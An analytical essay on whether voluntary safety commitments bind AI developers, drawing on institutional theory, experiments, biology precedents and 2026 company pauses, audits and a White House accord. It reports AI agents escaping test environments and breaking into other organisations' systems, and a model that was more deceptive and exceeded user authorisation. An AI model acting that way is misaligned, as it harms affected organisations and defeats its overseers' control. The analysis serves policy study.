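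To measure how strong an institution is, Hindriks compares the motives for keeping its rule with the gain from breaking it. Let *c* be what someone gets by keeping the rule while the others keep it, and *d* what they get by breaking it alone, so that the temptation is *d* − *c*. Acceptance adds an amount δn to the value of keeping the rule. Expected sanctions take δs off the value of breaking it. The person is indifferent when

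*c* + δn = *d* − δs, or in other words δn + δs = *d* − *c*.

The sum δn + δs is the weight of the rule, and δn alone can be called its own weight. People comply when the weight is greater than the temptation. Hindriks defines the strength of the institution as the weight it has divided by the weight it needs. In his example, cheating in an exam is worth 20 to students and honesty is worth 10, so the temptation is 10. If the sanctions in an honour code count for 4 with them and the code itself for 2, its strength is 6/10, or 0.6, and many will cheat. At another university the sanctions are the same, but the students mind cheating more, so the code itself counts for 8. Its strength is 12/10, or 1.2, and they stay honest.

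Suppose that in the invented example the testing rule on its own has a weight of $100 million with the developer, and that the developer expects sanctions worth $150 million, for example a one-in-four chance of losing $600 million. The table shows this case and some variations, all illustrative, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Own weight | Expected sanctions | Temptation | Surplus or deficit | Strength |
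|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 150 | 400 | −150 | 0.63 |
| Developer cares more about the rule | 260 | 150 | 400 | +10 | 1.03 |
| Developer expects heavier sanctions | 100 | 310 | 400 | +10 | 1.03 |
| Either of these, in a booming market | 260 or 100 | 150 or 310 | 500 | −90 | 0.82 |
| Both motives strong, in a booming market | 300 | 300 | 500 | +100 | 1.20 |

At the starting point, the rule weighs 250 against a temptation of 400, so the developer breaks it. The developer would follow the rule if its weight rose by more than 150, either because the developer came to care more about it or because others made sanctions heavier or more likely. Quicker tests would also help by reducing the temptation.

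A rule with a surplus of 10 is effective, since the developer keeps it, but it isn't strong, because the developer would break it if a booming market raised the temptation to 500. Hindriks calls a rule "strong" only if people would keep following it under more difficult conditions. So a developer's compliance in quiet years is weak evidence of what it will do when a competitor is about to overtake it.

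The measure helps organise the question but can't answer it by itself. Nobody knows how many dollars a chief executive would forgo to avoid breaking a promise, and if we infer the weight from conduct, we can't then use it to explain that conduct. The formula also assumes that the others are keeping the rule. And it adds the two motives as if neither affected the other, but managers who face a fixed fine might come to see it as the price of an early release and stop feeling bad about breaking the rule.

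Sanctions can also lead people to accept a rule. Singapore banned chewing gum in 1992 and backed the ban with hefty fines, and Hindriks thinks that people who first complied for fear of the fines later took pride in a clean city. His evidence includes a survey in which 96.3 percent of respondents agreed that visitors admire the city's cleanliness. The survey doesn't show what they would do if the fines were removed. If Hindriks is right, acceptance in this case followed coercive sanctions.

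### From acceptance to compliance

The hope that acceptance is enough rests on an argument like this:

1. The frontier developers have accepted the rule that outsiders finish testing a model before its release.
2. Whoever accepts a rule believes that they ought to keep it.
3. Whoever believes that they ought to keep a rule has some motive to keep it.
4. This motive is stronger than the temptation to break the rule.
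5. So the developers will keep the rule.

A signature is weak evidence that a developer has accepted a rule, because a company that only acknowledges the rule might also sign to avoid being the one that refuses. It is also unclear whose acceptance counts, since the head of safety may believe in the rule while the people who set the release date don't.

Hart and Hindriks link acceptance to personal belief by definition. On Gilbert's account, a group can accept a rule as a body without its members believing in it, so the link fails. The members still have a duty to each other, which might motivate them, but that is a different motive from the one in the argument.

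The claim that a belief about what one ought to do gives one some motive is easier to accept. People who do what they think is wrong often feel guilty, and most would give something up to avoid that. Some philosophers would insist that a person can hold such a belief and feel nothing. The argument about developers can still hold if a few people are like that, as long as they don't run the companies.

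The argument depends on the premise that the motive to comply outweighs the temptation to break the rule, and nothing in the idea of acceptance supports that premise. A developer can sincerely accept the testing rule, give it an own weight of 100, and still release early to gain 400. This would not make it a hypocrite, because it does care about the rule, though less than it cares about the gain.

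The premise is true of some rules. For nearly a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, largely because men would not marry women whose feet were unbound. Hindriks draws on Gerry Mackie's study of how the practice ended within a generation. Families formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge worked without police because, once enough families had joined, a girl with natural feet could find a husband, and families no longer had a reason to break it. An education campaign and criticism from abroad had prepared the way for the pledge.

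A pledge to finish safety tests lacks this feature if the payoff table is roughly right. In the illustration, the last developer still gains $400 million by releasing early when every other developer has joined. If developers would willingly wait once they knew the others would too, their problem resembles footbinding, and a credible joint promise could solve it. Executives who say they would slow down if everyone did are describing that kind of problem. They may be sincere, but an executive who hoped to be the only one not to slow down would say the same thing.

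### A small fine that people vote for

In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested whether acceptance of a rule can make up for a sanction too small to deter. Each member of a three-person group received 20 points to keep or contribute to a common pool. Each point in the pool earned half a point for every member, or a point and a half in total, so the group did best if everyone contributed everything. But a member who kept all 20 points ended up 10 points better off than if she had contributed them, whatever the others did.

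The rule was to pay in all 20 points. Groups had either no fine for breaking it, a fine of 4 points, or a fine of 14. A player gained 10 points by breaking the rule, so a purely selfish player would break it under the fine of 4 and obey it under the fine of 14. In part of the experiment Tyran and Feld imposed the fine, and in another part the group members voted on whether to have it.

When the experimenters imposed the small fine, people contributed roughly 40 percent of their points, not much more than without a fine. Groups that had voted for the same fine contributed more than 60 percent. The large fine raised contributions above 90 percent even when the experimenters imposed it.

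In Hindriks's terms, the small fine left a gap of 6 points for the rule's own weight to fill. For many people, it apparently did so only after a vote. Tyran and Feld found that a vote in favour led people to expect more cooperation from others, and that people tended to obey when they expected others to. This suggests that much of the extra weight came from reassurance that others would obey too, which fits the idea that people hate to be the only one who keeps a rule.

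Groups that vote for a fine may cooperate more because they contain more cooperative people to begin with. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman controlled for this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) by having a computer decide at random whether a group's vote would count. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and ended up with the same rules, some by vote and some by chance. A rule change still increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it.

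So acceptance can change conduct even when the sanctions stay the same. It is less clear how much of this applies to AI companies. The players had only a few dollars at stake and did not answer to shareholders. The fine was also certain, since the experimenters saw every contribution and deducted the points themselves, which makes it more like a tax authority's penalty than a loss of reputation. And even after a vote, people kept more than a third of the points they were supposed to contribute. A heavy fine that nobody had voted for worked much better than a light one that people had chosen.

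### Two rules among biologists

Scientists have tried to govern dangerous research by agreement among themselves, with very different results. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, including some that would put genes for antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. No law required anyone to agree, but no laboratory is known to have broken the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions graded by risk.

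The other rule concerned editing the genes of human embryos and letting them grow into children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that this would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. More than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned him, his university dismissed him, and at the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

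Most biologists seem to have accepted both rules, so something else must explain the difference. Scientists had little temptation to break the 1974 pause. It lasted about seven months, only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and the people most at risk from an escaped bacterium were the researchers themselves. There was also hardly any industry yet to reward whoever went first. And acceptance wasn't the only reason to comply, because scientists had reason to fear that politicians would step in if they didn't restrain themselves.

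Later events support this reading. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the precautions a condition of its grants. Within a year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a DNA carrier that the institutes had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. These researchers belonged to the same scientific community, and by then the rule was written down and backed by a funder, but they were also competing with other groups.

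He Jiankui stood to become famous as the first person to do something that many others could have done. A ban on embryo editing also had no fixed end, so anyone with the skills would keep being tempted. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did, and the prospect of punishment didn't stop him, perhaps because he thought it unlikely or expected admiration instead. His case therefore doesn't show that coercion would have succeeded where acceptance failed. The rule also didn't fail completely, since almost everybody else kept it, though many of them may never have wanted to edit an embryo.

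### When a single breach does the harm

Many rules work if almost everybody follows them. A fishery survives a few poachers, and a tax system survives some cheats. The rule against editing embryos was different, because one man's breach was enough to produce the gene-edited children it was meant to prevent, and the court did not sentence him until a year after the twins were born. Rules on dangerous AI models are similar if one untested release could cause a disaster. Even a small added risk of disaster can outweigh the developer's gain, as in the earlier illustration.

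Average acceptance is therefore the wrong measure. To extend the invented example, suppose five developers each face a temptation of 400 and expect sanctions worth 150. The rule's own weight is 600 for four of them and 100 for the fifth. A survey of the industry would find overwhelming support for testing, and the rule's average weight, including sanctions, is 650, far more than the 400 needed. But for the fifth developer the total is only 250, so it releases its untested model anyway.

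Repeated releases make this worse. If five developers each release four models a year, and each release has an independent 95 percent chance of complying with the rule, the chance of a year without a breach is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. Developers watch each other, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. One breach might also prompt others, as in the payoff table.

The other developers' acceptance can still help indirectly. People who believe in a rule are more willing to punish those who break it, even when they lose something by doing so, and a developer that foresees this has a reason to comply that doesn't depend on its own conscience. But in the same illustration, a developer that gives the testing rule no weight would comply only if it expected, before releasing the model, sanctions of more than $400 million.

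## What AI companies did with the rules they had accepted

AI companies have made public promises about safety since at least 2023, and in 2026 some of those became expensive to keep. The companies' conduct is better evidence than an experiment with a few dollars at stake, but it is harder to interpret.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to follow a rule that no law requires it to follow. To find out whether such a commitment was binding in effect, we can ask:

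1. Was it costly to keep?
2. Did the company keep it?
3. Would the company have done the same without it?

The commitment passes only if the answers are yes, yes and no. The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what the same company would have done that year without the promise. In the invented example, a developer seems to give up $400 million by finishing the outside test. But if its engineers already suspected a flaw that would drive customers away, an early release would have earned much less, and the developer might have waited even without a rule.

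A company that complies for fear of bad publicity may or may not be doing so because of its promise. The promise made a difference if the company complies because people would think less of it for breaking its word. But a company whose model has just broken into somebody's computers would fear bad publicity just as much if it had never promised anything.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, help people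 recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set no penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30, or 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. The average was 53.3 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, although it had signed only five months before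 the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

The companies did best on the rules that were easiest for them to follow. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92.2 percent, but half the companies made no image or sound models and received the points even though they had nothing to mark.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only 17 percent fits their other results, since none of the other five met more than two of the three requirements. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4 percent.

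Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published about themselves, so their scores don't establish that companies keep only the promises that cost little. A company could guard its weights well without publishing how, since a full description of its security would help a thief. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low scores on rewards, because a reward attracts nobody unless the company advertises it. Eight companies scored zero on rewards too, and most of them probably failed to do what they had promised.

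In other respects the scoring was generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for instance, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there. Some promises, such as the one to "advance privacy", were also so vague that a company could cite almost anything as evidence of keeping them.

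The scores are weakest as evidence of whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises fitted its ordinary business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The forum's guidance may have helped its members comply, or the companies that joined may already have cared more about safety. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they changed anything because of it. Nobody asked for such reports in 2023, and it is too late to reconstruct them.

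### A deadline in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a more demanding promise. Before the next summit, in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

METR, one of the organisations that now assess OpenAI from the inside, counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, when the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing safety information in time. Google replied that it was honouring them. The companies that missed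 the deadline faced no penalty because the commitments did not include one.

Writing a framework takes a few people a few months, so even the twelve companies that published one hadn't given up much. Giving up a model would be a far more serious test of the promise, and we can't predict from a count of documents whether the companies would pass it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of capability and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The policy influenced the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards of the next level because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. It had those safeguards ready, so it didn't have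 to pause.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company mainly argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the higher-level safeguards alone.

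*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger TheZvi, reproduces and discusses a list of complaints against Anthropic by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that the company abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give adequate assurance about the risks. Calvin also cites Anthropic's remark, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is true, a developer in second place always has a reason to keep going, and so does the leader as soon as somebody gets close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. TheZvi accepts that these were costly, but thinks Anthropic had to do several of them for other reasons.

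Anthropic's argument about the world being less safe is serious, because the developer that waits alone does worst in the invented payoff table. But the argument supports the claim that the old rule was bad, and doesn't show that it was binding. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it made the pledge anyway. When the pledge looked likely to become a burden, the company withdrew it. It did so openly, which is better than breaking the pledge in secret, and nobody can be sure that it would have refused to pause had the old version stayed in force. Still, the most natural reading is that the pledge influenced Anthropic less than the temptation to abandon it, which the company had foreseen.

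The new policy relies instead on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one goal, to build an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic set the goal in February with a target date of January 1, 2027, and says it met the goal early, on October 6. But the company had only expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so failure would not have broken a promise. It can also change its goals as long as it records the change. Anthropic keeps changing the policy's thresholds too. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two of them, on the automation of AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons.

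Part of the old pledge survives. Amodei (November 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what the company itself believes, so it would be very hard for an outsider to prove a breach.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies have nevertheless made sacrifices since then. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training on feedback) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent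 to the compute needed to run the models it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause.

OpenAI describes the August pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop development when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. The Preparedness Framework has a more specific rule for Critical models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It restarted its largest run on August 28, four days before it made the designation official. Whether it followed the rule depends on whether it had specified adequate safeguards by August 28, which was for OpenAI itself to judge.

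One of OpenAI's August rules was precise enough for outsiders to test. Staff were expected to pause an activity if monitoring raised an alarm about a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On September 20, a research model in training got around the controls that were supposed to keep it offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI therefore appears to have missed its limit by about two hours, a month after announcing it, although it may have complied if the 30 minutes start when the right team gets the alert.

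OpenAI then did much more than the rule required. It stopped other training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The public learned on October 23 that the pause was over. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes.

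During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News) reports that OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before and said more would follow soon. OpenAI gave up a product, and probably some revenue, but did not cede the market to competitors.

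It's also unclear which rule OpenAI was following. The company has spoken of an "extremely high bar" for releases, but it hasn't published a level of deception above which it won't release a model. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October with the same test results, nobody could have shown that the company had broken a promise.

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. That summer the company halted its outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On November 30 it took a larger step, delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and will now wait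 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but delaying a company's main product that long probably is expensive. Shareholders didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had been on the stock market for 11 days, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news could have moved the price, so we shouldn't conclude that investors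 were rewarding the company for safety.

In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and nine months later it paused without citing a promise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei writes that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends) before it trained the next generation. Anthropic set the standard and postponed the training to meet it at about the same time. The company gave something up by waiting and deserves credit for that, but the pause is weak evidence that a rule can bind a company that wants to break it.

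### Why did they stop?

These episodes have at least four plausible explanations, and more than one could be true. The companies may have followed rules they had accepted. They may have stopped because their models were becoming dangerous to the companies and their customers. They may have feared for their reputations, or they may have worried about lawsuits and investigations.

| Explanation | What fits it | What fits it less well |
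|---|---|---|
| Accepted rules | OpenAI said that it was acting on its commitment, and it tightened controls when Astra approached a threshold in its framework. | No published rule fixed the length of the pauses or the bar for GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| Prudence | OpenAI's pauses followed escapes, and it spent them repairing its defences. Anthropic used its delay to protect its weights from theft. | The companies had known for years that such things could happen, and mostly acted afterwards. |
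| Reputation | The companies acted while journalists and politicians were watching, and announced what they had done. | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also told the public that OpenAI had built a more deceptive model. |
| Legal exposure | By late September OpenAI faced a state lawsuit and questions from a foreign government. | Australia learned of the intrusions on its websites only in September, after the August pause. |

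Prudence explains more of what the companies did than any other motive. A developer whose agents keep getting out of their test environments has urgent reasons to stop and fix the containment, whether or not it has ever published a policy. Prudence also explains the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been a bad product. Legal exposure is harder to rule out as a motive than it appears from the table, because breaking into another company's computers creates a legal risk long before anyone sues.

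The best evidence that the rules had an effect is the timing of OpenAI's response. After concluding on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI extended its most demanding monitoring to everything the model did with tools. The Hugging Face incident had happened in July, so it doesn't explain the timing by itself. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in 2025, before it had such a model, so it had committed in advance to treating this finding as important. Without the framework, its staff might have spent time arguing about whether the test results mattered. A prudent company without such a rule might also have tightened its controls after seeing those results, but the rule probably made OpenAI's response faster or stricter.

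That would be an effect, though a much smaller one than making a company give up something it badly wants. These stops were also all short, and the companies kept selling their existing models throughout. We would learn more if a developer stopped for six months while a competitor overtook it.

The public record of these decisions is also subject to selection bias, because companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose that they considered one and decided against it. If a developer pauses in three cases out of ten, outsiders may hear only about those three.

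Some people who welcome the restraint still don't want to depend on it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model, but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to agree in part. The essay that announced the company's voluntary delay also calls for regulators with the power to block both a model's release and its training. He could want this because he doubts that voluntary restraint will last, or because a law would put his competitors under the same burden.

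### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is shorter than any of the company policies. Mascellino reports that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
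3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

"Should" is a weak word for a promise, since people say it about things they have no firm plan to do. The accord contains a firmer promise towards the end, where the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard points out. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

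Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a bigger problem than the missing penalties, because an auditor can only assess whether controls work "as intended" by the company, and a company that intends very little can pass.

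Several large companies also did not sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 promises.

On December 3, officials met the signatories again and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists from the White House's statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the roadmap more fully from the same statement. The last column of the table gives the minimum evidence an outsider should want before believing that a company has met the date.

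| Date | What the companies agreed | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The company names the auditor, which has no other stake in the company and can see the models and the monitoring records. |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas | The company publishes dates for particular controls, so that outsiders can notice if it misses one. |
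| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | The company publishes standards that an unsafe practice could fail. |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The committee meets, has the auditor's findings in front of it, and reports what it found. |

The dates improve on the accord itself, because anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has announced an auditor. But they are modest, since the December roadmap is only a plan for building controls, and a company could deliver it on time with the controls still years away. Similarly, a company whose board committee never meets could still claim that it aimed to hold a meeting.

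If OpenAI and Anthropic met the first deadline, it would be the weakest evidence that the accord changed anything, since both had already invited outside evaluators in. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to this before the accord and has begun working with evaluators. It would be better evidence if Meta or xAI hired an auditor with real access in December, having had no such plan in September. Even then, the accord would only have led a company to appoint an auditor, which is a very small burden for a frontier developer.

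Complying with the accord will become expensive for a developer when an auditor reports that the controls on its nearly finished model don't work and a competitor is about to release a model. In the invented example, the developer stands to gain $400 million that week by carrying on without repairing the controls. If it repairs them first, and publishes enough of the auditor's report to show that it had a reason not to, the accord will have passed a test that none of the earlier promises clearly passed.

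## Whether anyone can see a breach

Every sanction, coercive or not, depends on somebody noticing the breach and convincing whoever would impose the sanction that the breach happened. If nobody outside a developer learns that it skipped a required test, customers can't leave over it and a court can't fine the developer.

### The chance of detection and the size of the loss

The expected sanction is the chance that the breach comes out multiplied by the loss that follows. Call the chance *q*, the loss *L* and the temptation *T*. If nothing else restrains the developer, it keeps the rule only if

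*q* × *L* > *T*, or in other words *L* > *T* / *q*.

In the invented example, the developer gains $400 million from a breach. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the loss has to exceed $400 million / 0.2 = $2 billion, which is five times the gain. That threshold falls to $800 million if the chance is 50 percent and rises to $8 billion if it is 5 percent.

If the developer gives the rule itself a weight of 100, as in the earlier illustration, sanctions only have to cover the remaining 300, and the necessary loss falls to $1.5 billion. When detection is poor, even a modest willingness to follow the rule for its own sake greatly reduces the penalty needed.

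False accusations weaken deterrence, so customers who punish every rumour deter less than their anger suggests. Suppose a developer that keeps the rule still has a 5 percent chance of suffering the same loss because people wrongly believe it cheated. Breaking the rule then raises its risk by only 15 percentage points, so the loss has to exceed $400 million / 0.15, or about $2.7 billion, to deter it.

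Late detection also raises the loss needed to deter a breach. If the developer gains $1.2 billion by releasing three models early before anyone notices, sanctions would have to cost it more than that, even if discovery were then certain.

A legislature can in principle make up for poor detection by raising the fine, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968. Customers are less able to do this, because they can't withdraw more business than they give. In the example, if all the sales they might withdraw are worth $1.5 billion to the developer, a 20 percent chance of detection is too low to deter a breach, however outraged they are. Fines are also limited, since a bankrupt company can't pay, but the limit is usually higher.

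How well a sanction deters a developer depends on how likely the developer itself thinks it is to be caught. A company knows about its own past incidents that never became public, so it may have good reason to think it is more likely to get away with a breach than the public assumes.

### What outsiders can observe

Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but it is harder to see whether the company finished the required testing first. Under the rule in the invented example, an outside tester always knows whether the testing is finished, but may not be free to say so. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the rule also required developers to let the tester announce that it has not finished, the chance of detection would be close to 100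 percent, and a loss of little more than $400 million would be enough to deter a breach. This seems an easy improvement, since the announcement would give away no trade secrets.

Rules on training runs are harder to check. The operator of a data centre knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The proposal that cloud providers should identify their largest customers relies on this knowledge. But the operator may not know whether those chips are training a new model or serving an old one, and when a developer owns its data centres, there is no separate operator to report on it. A duty to stop training when a test shows a dangerous capability is even harder to check, because an outsider would need to know both the test result and whether the run stopped.

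Outsiders can try to estimate the compute used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If an outsider knows the number of chips but only that the run lasted between 50 and 150 days, the estimate ranges from 1.7 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26. A legal threshold of 3 × 10^26 would fall inside that range, so the outsider could not tell whether the developer had crossed it.

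The research group Epoch AI has published such estimates for many models. OpenAI stopped releasing the figures needed to make them with GPT-4 in 2023, and it isn't clear that anyone outside the companies has a reliable number for the leading closed models of 2026, whose weights the developers keep private.

Compulsory compute reporting would replace such guesses with a figure from the developer or its cloud provider. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that at least one AI company measure the compute used in a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could do the same. But a developer with its own data centres would be reporting on itself, and the figure wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the model. If the reports went only to a government office, customers and competitors would learn nothing from them.

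A company's internal use of a model is mostly visible only to its staff. Outsiders can see it if the company lets them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text in which the models reason before they act. But METR could only assess companies that agreed to take part.

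Competitors mostly face the same obstacle. Brundage and colleagues list, among the questions people need answered, whether a developer can verify that its rivals are following best practice rather than cutting corners. In the payoff table, a developer that wrongly suspects its competitor of skipping the test expects to do better by skipping it too. So when developers can't see what their rivals are doing, cooperation can break down even if nobody has cheated.

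### How the intrusions of 2026 came to light

Several developers' AI agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026, and the dates are rare evidence of how long it takes the public to learn what happens inside a company.

| Systems entered, and whose agents | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Up to July 13 | July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
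| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| RubyGems, a software library service (OpenAI) | May 11 | Unknown | May 12; OpenAI's role on September 11 | RubyGems, then outside researchers and OpenAI |

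OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in came out within about a week, largely because Hugging Face had noticed it and said so. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reports that OpenAI published this on July 21.

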